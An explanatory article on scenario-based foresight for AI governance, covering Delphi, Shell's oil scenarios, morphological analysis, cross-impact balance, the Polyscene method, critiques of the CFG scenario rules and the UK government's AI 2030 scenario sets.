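# Scenario-based foresight for governing advanced AI

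## What scenarios and foresight are

Scenario-based foresight is a way of preparing decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Analysts describe several different futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. Military planners, oil companies and research ministries have used it since the mid-twentieth century. Governments, international bodies and think tanks now apply it to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time and their more capable successors.

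Suppose a ministry must decide this year whether to create an agency to test advanced AI systems before their release. Parliament needs two years to pass the law, and the agency will need about as long to hire staff, so the decision depends on what AI will be able to do in roughly five years. Two of the ministry's experts, who both know the field, disagree on this. One expects systems that carry out months of research without supervision, while the other expects a more reliable version of the office assistants people already use. The ministry cannot simply wait for them to agree, because if the first expert is right, it will have no agency when those systems arrive.

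### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A forecast states that something will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that someone can score later. For example, a forecaster might say, "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2031 an AI system will take a six-month software project from specification to release without human help." In January 2032 anyone can check whether the event occurred. One result proves little about a 30 per cent estimate, but a forecaster who has made a few hundred such statements has a track record.

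A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, without claiming that it will. *Imagination*, a chapter in a foresight textbook, defines it as a systematic account of a possible future and the paths of development that lead to it. The ministry's example might then run as follows. Between 2027 and 2030, AI systems learn to check their own work, and long software projects become cheap. Three firms own the systems and rent them out for less than a junior engineer's wage. By 2031, the tax office and the hospitals depend on them, and no public body has ever tested them. Nobody attaches a probability to this story. It is useful to the ministry because officials can question each step in the chain of causes.

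Readers easily mistake a single scenario for a forecast, so practitioners usually build a scenario set: several scenarios that differ from one another and that people use together. In the ministry's second scenario, progress slows in 2028 because the systems never become reliable enough to work alone. In its third, the ability arrives on time but a few governments keep it inside their security services. (Morphological analysis, which lists every combination of chosen factors and removes the inconsistent ones, is one way of finding such a set.)

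Foresight is a wider activity than writing scenarios. Daheim (2023), in *R&I Foresight*, a paper for the European Commission, uses the Commission's definition, "the disciplined analysis of alternative futures", and adds that the analysis should inform present decisions and draw on people beyond the usual experts. Monteiro and Dal Borgo, in *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, a working paper for the OECD, put even more weight on action, defining strategic foresight as the ability to explore possible futures and act on the results now. For the ministry, then, foresight would mean using the scenarios as well as writing them. Officials would choose the factors, write the scenarios with engineers and hospital managers, test the draft law against each scenario and rewrite the clauses that fail.

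The field has never fully agreed on its terms. European researchers agreed around the turn of the century to distinguish "foresight" from "forecasting", while people in many other regions continued to use the two words interchangeably, according to *Foresight* (Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues, 2024), a history of the field from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research.

The ministry's position is hard because it faces deep uncertainty, which means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the relevant probabilities, causal models or values. Besides giving different probabilities, its two experts disagree about whether more computing power will produce the ability in question at all, and perhaps about whether the ability would be welcome. If one of them puts the chance of the six-month software project at 5 per cent and the other at 80, the average represents neither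 view, and a policy based on it may suit neither outcome.

Many unknowns are less severe than this. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, explains in *Scenarios* (1985) that Shell's managers were used to risking $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling without knowing what they would find. They had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures, and ways of spreading the risk over many wells. When Wack's team gave the same managers scenarios about oil politics, they had nothing comparable to judge them by and did not know what to do with them. The ministry has some data on AI, but it has no stock of earlier cases comparable to Shell's other wells.

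### Three kinds of scenario

People who work on the future use the word "scenario" more loosely than the definition above allows. Lena Börjeson and her colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), went through nine earlier classifications of futures studies, found no consensus on them, and proposed to sort scenarios by the question that the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", exploratory scenarios answer "what can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "how can a specific target be reached?". Each kind has two sub-types, which FoAM, a network of art and research studios, lists in its notes on scenario methods. Applied to the ministry's problem, they come out roughly like this:

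| Kind | Sub-type | A question about AI in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will the best systems do if development goes on as expected? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will they do if the supply of advanced chips halves in 2028? |
| Exploratory | External | What could happen to AI, whatever the ministry does? |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What could happen if the ministry creates its testing agency? |
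| Normative | Preserving | How could existing regulators get every leading system tested before release? |
| Normative | Transforming | How could the country reach that target if existing institutions stand in the way? |

Calling the predictive rows scenarios is contentious. Börjeson and her colleagues concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected this use of the word, and they keep it only because many practitioners use it that way. On the stricter definition, a predictive scenario is just a forecast, and there is a practical reason for calling it one. Cuhls and colleagues describe a 1973 German study of waste whose author built three alternative scenarios and then concluded that the most likely future lay somewhere in between. This reduced the three scenarios to the uncertainty range of a single forecast, which gave readers little help in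 deciding what to do if the extreme case occurred.

An official who wants to test a policy mostly needs the external sub-type, because a future that already contains the testing agency cannot show what the country would have lost without it. Normative scenarios serve a different need and assume an agreed target, which the ministry may not have. If the parties to a dispute want different things from AI, a normative scenario can describe one side's aim in detail, but it cannot settle whose aim should count.

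### Where the methods came from

Scenario methods began in several places, and the people in each wanted something different from them, which is partly why no standard method has formed.

The earliest was the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, which did research for the US military. Kahn, a former nuclear scientist, worked there in the 1950s and took up the word "scenario" for descriptions of the future written as if by people living in it. He wanted planners to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, though they had almost no past experience to draw on. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the technique to social questions, public policy and eventually the plans of large corporations.

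Other RAND researchers wanted nearly the opposite, a single best answer. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi method to logicians and mathematicians at RAND who ran experiments in the early 1950s on how well groups of experts predict. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts how Dalkey and Helmer asked four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States.

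In a Delphi exercise, a coordinator sends the same questionnaire to each expert, and the experts never debate face to face. The coordinator then sends back a summary of the answers, usually a statistical one, without saying who gave which answer, and the experts answer again in light of it. After several rounds, the coordinator reports the group's view as a statistic, such as the median. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from swaying the others. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that in most cases the answers converged markedly, with the spread shrinking each round. This convergence is weaker evidence of accuracy than of agreement, since experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike standing alone.

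RAND itself published the harshest criticism of the Delphi method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged it by the standards of social experiments and test design, and called it "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". According to Cuhls and colleagues, Delphi surveys then fell out of use in most countries other than Japan, though the criticism was aimed more at how people ran the surveys than at the method. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Sackman's summary, which condemns Delphi "in principle and probably in practice".

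In France, Gaston Berger founded a Centre d'Études Prospectives at about the time of Kahn's work at RAND, and the school that developed around the idea became known as *la prospective*. Bertrand de Jouvenel and Michel Godet are among its best-known later figures. Berger's scenarios were normative. He meant them to describe a desirable future that the state could shape its policies towards. A follower of Berger advising a ministry on advanced AI would first ask what the ministry wanted AI to do for the country, whereas a Delphi panel would give it a median date for some capability.

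Shell turned to scenarios because its planners had stopped trusting their forecasts. From 1965 the company ran a worldwide planning system that looked six years ahead. Managers had designed it, in Wack's words, for a world of "more of the same". In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise led by Kahn at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history that draws on the company's scenario archives, describes the two worlds Shell took from the exercise: a "Belle Epoque" of free trade and steady growth, and a "world of internal contradictions" in which governments took control of oil and the major oil companies declined.

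Wack's own contribution was to separate what events had already settled, which he called predetermined elements, from what was still open. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, one knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. To find predetermined elements in the oil market, his team studied the exporting countries one at a time and found none that had both ample reserves and an economy able to absorb the revenue. The countries with the most oil to sell therefore had good reason to leave it in the ground, however much oil consumers forecast they would need.

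In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. The A scenarios all had an oil supply disruption in 1975, and they differed in whether private enterprise dealt with it, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. The B scenarios assumed that enough oil would be available, mainly to show how much would have to go right for that to happen. One B scenario, which the planners nicknamed "three miracles", required explorers to strike oil in every province at once, exporters to run down their reserves willingly, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. The real disruption came in the autumn of 1973, with the oil embargo.

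Accounts differ on what Shell gained from this. Shell (2013), in a book for the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios, says its decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Harvard Business Review (2013) is more careful, holding that scenario planning of the Shell type was never really about prediction. Wack's account is the least flattering. He reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that planners had to change the picture of the world that managers acted on, and that producing a well-made document was the wrong goal.

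*Ghost in a Shell* describes influence as a further purpose of Shell's scenarios. Shell passed its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and later used scenarios to present a future in which multinational oil companies still had a leading and respectable part. Wack himself also mentions the briefings to governments, but whether influence was the main purpose is a matter of interpretation. It is fair to ask the same question about any scenarios whose author has a stake in the outcome, including those written by AI companies.

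National technology foresight was meant to help governments decide what research to fund. Japan was the first country to survey its experts regularly with the Delphi method. According to Cuhls and colleagues, a 1984 comparative report by John Irvine and Ben Martin stirred interest in such exercises, Germany repeated the Japanese survey at the start of the 1990s, and the United Kingdom, France and South Korea followed. Martin's 1995 definition gives the purpose as finding the areas of strategic research and the emerging technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits". Many programmes have since widened their scope beyond technology. In an OECD survey that Daheim summarises, programmes in South Korea and China stood out for lists of key technologies, and programmes in Japan, Finland and Germany for scenarios.

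### What people do with a finished set

Officials commonly use a finished scenario set in one of three ways. In a stress test, they check how a policy performs in each scenario, as Shell did when it asked its main operating companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the A scenarios. If every policy fails in some scenario, choosing among them requires decision rules. In backcasting, officials start from a desired future, such as one in which independent testers examine every leading AI system before release, and work back to the laws, budgets and staff needed first. In a shock test, they add a sudden event to a scenario, such as a criminal group stealing a leading AI system, and check whether the policy and the people who must carry it out would cope.

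## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

A stress test can reveal a weakness in a policy only if at least one scenario exposes it, so the choice of scenarios matters as much as the test. Most methods begin with critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. Analysts give each factor a few possible values, and a scenario starts as one combination of these values, such as "fast progress, one dominant developer, no treaty". The methods differ in how many factors they can handle and how they choose which combinations to develop into stories.

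### The two-by-two matrix

A common method uses two factors. Workshop participants list the forces that could shape their subject, pick the two they consider most uncertain and give each two extreme values. Combining these values produces a grid of four cells, and the group writes one story per cell. The ministry that is deciding whether to create a testing agency might cross the speed of AI progress (gradual or fast) with the number of leading developers (one or several). The four resulting scenarios would fit on a flipchart, and officials might still remember them a year later.

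The grid leaves out every factor that is not on its axes. Suppose seven other yes/no questions also matter to the ministry, including whether anyone can download the strongest models. Each cell then covers 2⁷ = 128 different worlds, and its story describes only one of them. In the cell with fast progress and several developers, the strongest models might run only on the developers' own computers, where the agency could order changes even after release. Or they might be free to download, in which case such an order would have little effect because copies would already be widely available. The draft law does well in one of these worlds and badly in the other, but the officials will read only about the one the writer happened to choose.

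Choosing the axes also takes judgement, which the finished grid does not show. Nine factors give 36 possible pairs of axes, each with its own four scenarios. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, object that workshop participants consider only the factors they have time for and may drift towards the futures that feel most familiar. The method also assumes that all four cells are possible. If fast progress tends to drive out all but one developer, a world with fast progress and several developers would be unlikely to last, but the ministry would not learn this from the method.

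### Strategic parameters

Some researchers on AI risk call these uncertain factors strategic parameters. Matthijs Maas defines them as the facts that largely determine what kind of problem governing advanced AI is, and so which responses could work. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, common examples are how long it will take AI to transform society, how fast its abilities will then grow, and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend (the alignment problem).

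Convergence Analysis also points out that one actor may be able to change a condition that another must take as given. An international treaty on AI is largely outside the control of a small country's ministry, but it is partly the US government's choice. An American official should therefore not list it as an outside uncertainty when choosing factors.

Analysts combine parameters because the effects may not simply add up. Convergence Analysis illustrates this with a three-by-three grid that crosses timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, with degrees of difficulty for alignment. The three timelines are business as usual, about 20 years, and about five years. Someone considering each parameter separately might prefer 20 years to five, and easy alignment to hard. But if alignment is easy, AGI may do more good than harm, and the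 same person might then want it sooner.

Adding parameters quickly produces more combinations than anyone can read. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, used four parameters with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6). They assessed the law against each parameter separately, so they missed most of the effects of parameters acting together. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit for working through combinations by hand at around four to six parameters.

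Kilian and colleagues went far beyond that limit, with 14 parameters and 47 values in total, which give 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts what they expected for each parameter, then used a computational method to find four scenarios that capture clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that such scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. A future that no expert expects will also not form a cluster, although it may be the one a ministry most needs to consider.

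Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the probability of an existential catastrophe, with a smaller model inside each parameter. A user can represent a policy directly as a change to one parameter. However, this approach requires a great deal of work in advance, all of which has to be right, to model a process that has no precedent.

### Morphological analysis

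Morphological analysis makes a large number of combinations manageable by having analysts judge factors two at a time. Analysts choose the factors, fix the values that each can take and list every combination. They then judge whether each pair of values could hold in the same world. Rejecting a pair eliminates every combination that contains it. For the 14 parameters used by Kilian and colleagues, analysts would judge about a thousand pairs of values instead of 15 million combinations. Finally, they group the remaining combinations by similarity and write a story for each group.

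The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has published enough of its working for an outsider to check it. Between August 2024 and April 2025 it built a set of scenarios for advanced AI with this method, which the UK government also used for its own AI scenarios. The team began with 25 factors that could change a major decision on policy, investment or research. It then cut them to nine by looking for factors in the middle of the causal chain, as independent of one another as possible. It dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, as a cause that lay too far upstream, and job losses as a consequence that lay too far downstream. (Its tables name 22 of the 25.)

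Each of the nine factors is a yes/no question with a fairly exact test:

| Factor | What must be true for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out, on their own, well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
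| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools can prevent misuse that kills over a million people, does over 100 billion in economic damage or changes election outcomes by over 3% |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer give them accurate feedback |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
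| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least one year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can obtain the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
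| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of models above some threshold |

Tests like these have an advantage over an axis labelled "fast progress" because people can look back in 2030 and more or less agree on which answers came true. Their drawback is that they don't measure how far apart two cases are. A developer with an 11-month lead counts as the opposite of one with a 13-month lead, and a 13-month lead counts the same as a five-year lead.

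Nine yes/no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations and 36 pairs of factors to check. Some contradictions appear only when three factors meet, so the team looked at triplets as well, of which there are 84. It then published four exclusions:

| Combination removed | CFG's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D, no scalable alignment | Without automated R&D, badly aligned systems are a smaller danger |
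| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | The two leads cannot both hold unless an agreement coordinates development |
| Powerful open-weight models, no guardrails | The set should concentrate on misuse of open models |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated AI R&D | Governments would not race without the prospect of very rapid gains |

The factors fall into groups, and none of these four rules links factors in different groups. To find how many scenarios remain when the rules are applied strictly, one can therefore count the combinations allowed within each group and multiply the counts.

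- Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. If the answer on automated R&D is yes, all four combinations of the other two stand. If it is no, only "alignment solved, no rivalry" stands. That leaves five.
- Front-runner, narrow US lead and agreement have eight combinations, and one rule removes one of them. That leaves seven.
- Open weights and guardrails have four combinations, and again one rule removes one. That leaves three.
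- No rule touches economically useful agents, so both values stand.

The rules leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, a reduction by a factor of about 2.4. CFG's team then cut these to ten narratives, a further factor of 21, by discussing which clusters of worlds seemed distinct and important. The team may have applied other exclusions that it did not publish, but based on the published ones, most of the reduction came from judgement. The rules themselves are also partly judgements. CFG says it left out harmless open-weight models because they are less relevant to policy, not because they are unlikely.

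The rules also favor worlds with fast progress. Half of the 512 possible combinations include automated AI R&D, but 168 of the 210 that remain do. These counts are not probabilities, but an analyst who picked at random from the remaining combinations would get a fast-progress world four times out of five. This is partly due to an odd choice about alignment. If alignment matters little in worlds without automated R&D, analysts can ignore the factor there. CFG instead removed the ones where nobody has solved alignment. As a result, every remaining slow-progress world has a method for aligning systems too advanced for humans to judge, even if no such systems exist in it.

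### Two errors in the published rules

The rules do not match their explanations in two places, one of which concerns open-weight models. CFG says it excluded worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. A "yes" on guardrails means that they work, so it seems the rule should exclude the pairing "open weights yes, guardrails yes". The published rule instead excludes "open weights yes, guardrails no", which is much closer to the world the team wanted to keep.

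*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains the finished stories, does include such a world, in an ending called "Decentralised Mayhem". In December 2027 a research collective breaks the guardrails on a freely available model, and hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and town halls. If the team had applied the rule as published, this ending would probably have been removed. Most likely the team made a slip when writing the rule down, either putting a 0 in place of a 1 or recording the pairing it kept instead of the one it removed. Correcting the rule changes which worlds are among the 210 but not the total, because each version removes one pairing out of four. The definition also has a gap. It covers guardrails only in closed models and biological design tools, so strictly speaking none of the nine factors covers whether anyone misuses an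 open model.

The other error concerns the narrow US lead. The table of factors defines this as the leading American developer being less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but when CFG explains the exclusion, it describes the same factor as the US being at least one year ahead.

The rule makes sense only with the table's version. If an American company is a year ahead of all its competitors, it is also a year ahead of the Chinese ones, so the US lead cannot be narrow. An agreement could remove this conflict, because the front-runner could then be an international consortium, with American and Chinese firms behind it and level with each other. With the explanation's version, there would be no conflict to remove, since an American front-runner would imply a US lead of at least a year. The table's version still overlooks the case where a Chinese company is the clear front-runner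 and the leading American developer is "less than one year ahead" only in the sense that it is behind.

The two slips mean that a reader cannot reproduce the set of scenarios by following the published rules. The finished scenarios may still be good, because the team revised them for months after this step with help from outside experts.

### From combinations to stories

The finished set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. Some factors that the team had cut returned at this stage. The team had dropped the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of high-quality training text, judging it too far upstream, but it stops progress in Plateau. Taiwan was dropped for the same reason, but an invasion of Taiwan drives the ending called "Hot War". This is understandable, because a story needs causes and the causes lie upstream,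 but it means that the combinations of factors determine only part of each story.

The team had chosen morphological analysis to get beyond two axes, but Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the main page for readers, still introduces the scenarios with a two-by-two matrix of fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development. Özcan and colleagues concede that these dimensions are not precisely defined. If one reads them as "automated AI R&D" and "clear front-runner", the cell for fast and decentralised development alone contains 96 of the 210 surviving combinations. The grid is harmless as an introduction for readers, but an official who remembers only the grid is again limited to two axes, which morphological analysis was meant to avoid.

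The last step can be done more formally. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2021) describes a procedure that selects the fewest highly consistent combinations that together include every value of every factor, and reports its use for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. Anyone with the same scores would get the same selection. With yes/no factors, however, covering every value is easy. The four exclusions allow some pairs of exactly opposite combinations, and a single such pair includes all 18 values. A ministry with only those two scenarios would have no Plateau with mayhem in it, and probably no diplomacy.

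### Cross-impact balance

A pairwise check establishes whether two conditions can exist together, but not whether both would last given the rest of the scenario. For example, a world with automated AI R&D, no rivalry and no agreement breaks none of the four published rules, but the lack of rivalry might not last.

Cross-impact methods involve estimating how strongly each factor influences the others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the original version in 1966 as a card game. Experts estimated how probable each event was, and then how that probability would change if another event occurred. Critics objected that expert judgements could not support such elaborate calculations (Weimer-Jehle, 2009, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*). Cross-impact balance analysis, which dates from 2001, therefore replaces probabilities with simple scores, usually from −3 (strongly hinders)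 to +3 (strongly promotes).

The calculation is short. Let *z* be a scenario, which gives each factor *i* a value *zᵢ*. Let *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*) be the score for how much that value promotes value *l* of factor *j*. The total support for value *l* is then:

θⱼ(*l*) = Σᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *l*)

A scenario is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every alternative value *l*:

θⱼ(*zⱼ*) ≥ θⱼ(*l*)

Each factor must have the value that the other factors support most, with ties allowed. The following example uses three of CFG's factors and invented scores. Each score is the push towards a "yes", and the push towards a "no" is the same number with the opposite sign.

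| If this is the case | Automated R&D | Rivalry | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D: yes | – | +2 | +1 |
| Automated R&D: no | – | −2 | 0 |
| Rivalry: yes | +1 | – | −3 |
| Rivalry: no | 0 | – | +1 |
| Agreement: yes | −2 | −3 | – |
| Agreement: no | +1 | +1 | – |

Take the calm world again, with automated R&D, no rivalry and no agreement. Automated R&D pushes towards rivalry by 2, and the lack of an agreement adds 1. "Rivalry: yes" therefore has a total of +3 and "rivalry: no" has −3, but the scenario assumes no rivalry, so it fails. It fails on the agreement as well, where the total for "yes" is 1 + 1 = +2. The same sums for all eight combinations give:

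| Automated R&D | Rivalry | Agreement | Totals for "yes" | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | −1, −1, −2 | no |
| yes | yes | no | +2, +3, −2 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | −2, −1, +2 | no |
| yes | no | no | +1, +3, +2 | no |
| no | yes | yes | −1, −5, −3 | no |
| no | yes | no | +2, −1, −3 | no |
| no | no | yes | −2, −5, +1 | yes |
| no | no | no | +1, −1, +1 | no |

Two of the eight worlds remain, an arms race with automated R&D and a calm world in which an agreement limits automation. The published exclusions would have left six. In Weimer-Jehle's larger example, five acquaintances each approve of a statement, reject it or are indifferent, and only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray share an opinion although neither influences the other directly, so checking them as a pair would not have revealed the connection.

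The test is stricter, but its results depend on the scores. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls the method mathematically rigorous and lists literature reviews, expert consultations and experienced estimation as sources for the scores. If the experts in the example decide that an agreement has no effect on automated R&D and replace the −2 with 0, a third world becomes consistent, with automated R&D, an agreement and no rivalry. This may be the world many governments would most like to plan for. CFG's definition of an agreement does not settle which score is right, because it covers both a complete ban above a threshold and a rule that only designated international companies may exceed it.

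Analysts can also start from an inconsistent world and change its factors until they fit together. One rule is to switch every ill-fitting factor at once and repeat. This rule takes four steps to get from the calm world without an agreement to the world with an agreement and no automated R&D. Switching only the factor under the greatest pressure, which is rivalry, turns the same starting point into the arms race in one step. Weimer-Jehle notes that such rules always yield the same consistent scenarios but may differ in how many starting points lead to each, so analysts should not treat those counts as probabilities.

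*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines cross-impact balance with AI-simulated expert panels and adds time to the method. It simulates the period from 2025 to 2050 many times with random variation, and each run produces a linked sequence of scenarios. The runs show whether a consistent scenario persists when events depart from the simulated experts' scores, but not whether those scores are sound.

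### When a chain of events counts as a scenario

Standard cross-impact balance and morphological analysis both produce an end state. A scenario also needs the path to that state, because officials can intervene along the way. CFG's team chose the combinations first, then wrote the year-by-year stories by hand and did not check the paths for consistency.

Abdelwahed and colleagues, computer scientists at St Andrews and Aberdeen, proposed a test for the whole path in October 2026. An analyst using their program, Polyscene, first describes the subject as a set of facts and a list of events. Each event has conditions under which it can occur and changes that it brings about. The analyst also states what each actor wants. A narrative is then any permitted sequence of events up to a maximum length, which they call the budget, and it counts as a scenario if it meets four criteria:

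- It is internally consistent if no state along the way breaks a rule that the analyst has laid down, such as "an embargo requires a united cartel".
- It is relevant if at least one thing the organisation cares about ends with a different value from the one it had at the start.
- It is challenging if the main uncertain factors end differently from what the organisation expects.
- It is plausible if every actor has a reason for each action, the events connect causally, and no actor acts from a situation that the story has already passed through. An actor has a reason if the action serves its aims, answers an action directed at it, or sets up a later action that does one of these things.

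They demonstrate the criteria on a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise, with their own actors and events. War can break out, an importing country can resupply its ally, the oil cartel can impose an embargo or split, and the importer's economy can grow. With at most three events, there are 14 possible narratives, including the one in which nothing happens. Ten fail because they include an event with no consequences, such as a war to which nobody responds. Two more fail because they leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged. The remaining two are "war, resupply, embargo" and "the cartel splits, the economy grows".

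Polyscene also requires that no two scenarios in a set end with the same values for the main factors. This rule can be too strict. CFG's Arms Race scenario has two endings, open war and a lasting standoff, which call for very different planning. But none of the nine factors covers whether a war breaks out. If those nine were the main factors, Polyscene would count the two endings as one scenario unless they differed on at least one of those factors.

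Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, with up to five events per narrative. It returned eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs had exchanged strikes or fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about once in 45 tries.

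That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, and an informed reader in 2021 would probably have put the same three pairs near the top of a list. The researchers offer the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

A ministry may learn more from the events the program missed. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because a stoppage needs a chain of more than five events. For the Panama Canal, it could not produce the decision by the shipping company Maersk to move cargo across Panama by rail, because nobody had put a railway in the model.

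For wars, the Polyscene researchers based their 65 types of event on an existing classification of what states do to one another. They had no such classification for shipping, so they assembled 17 types from five sources and set the conditions and effects themselves. A ministry applying Polyscene to advanced AI would probably have to do the same for AI developers, regulators and rival governments. Any event it left off the list could never appear in a scenario.

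## Government scenario sets for AI in 2030

A ministry without time to build its own set of scenarios can use an existing one. The UK government has published two sets for AI in 2030, the second replacing the first. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has published four paths that AI's abilities might take by the same year.

### The first British set

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote five scenarios quickly so that they could inform the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted that November. It consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and government. Its report on the scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025.

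The team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties:

- Capability: what can AI systems do, and how fast do they improve?
- Ownership, access and constraints: who controls the systems, and who can get hold of them?
- Safety: can developers build systems that behave as intended, and can anyone check?
- Level and distribution of use: how much do people and businesses use AI, and for what?
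- Geopolitical context: do countries cooperate, or is there more conflict?

Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team used morphological analysis to remove the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted to help choose the final five. In the finished set, every scenario has a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each factor:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
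|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Five factors at five levels allow 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, so any five scenarios will leave out nearly all of them. It matters more that all five leave out strong global cooperation, with none scoring above 3 on that factor. Yet the office names stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" policy, because the problems in its scenarios are harder to manage when countermeasures stop at the border. The scenarios can illustrate the harm of weak cooperation, but not how a policy would fare if cooperation were strong. If the ministry from the earlier example wanted its testing agency to save money by accepting test results from partner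 countries, it could not test that plan against a scenario in which partners work together closely.

The scenarios also pair open access with low safety. The two with open access score 1 and 2 on safety, while the three with closed access score 4, 4 and 5. This link is plausible, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. But the set has no scenario where models are open and safe, or closed and unsafe, so an official whose policy fails in the "Wild West" cannot tell whether it failed because the models are open or because they are unsafe.

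### The 2026 replacement

On 15 June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it wrote with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The title is almost the same as the earlier set's, but the team rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them.

The factors changed less. The office made labour displacement a sixth factor, because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects their jobs. It moved constraints such as shortages of data and chips from the access factor to the capability factor. It also renamed the "safety" factor "security" and the "use" factor "adoption".

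The office says its methodology is the same as before, but its method chapter reports eliminating combinations and holding the experts' vote only for the 2023 exercise. For 2026, the chapter describes updated scales, stories that mostly reuse the old themes, one new theme, and checks by workshops and reviewers. Six factors with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, and the chapter does not explain why these five scenarios are the ones to plan for.

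The largest change is in how the set is organised. The office now sorts the scenarios by three trajectories for capability:

- If progress slows, AI systems write nearly all code and handle well-defined work about as well as a competent assistant, but they are poor at open-ended tasks and original ideas.
- If progress continues, they match an average person at most mental tasks and complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer.
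- If progress takes off, they outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks, because AI systems have automated AI research and each generation speeds up the next.

The scores in the scenario headings are as follows:

| Scenario | Closest scenario in the first set | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
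| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

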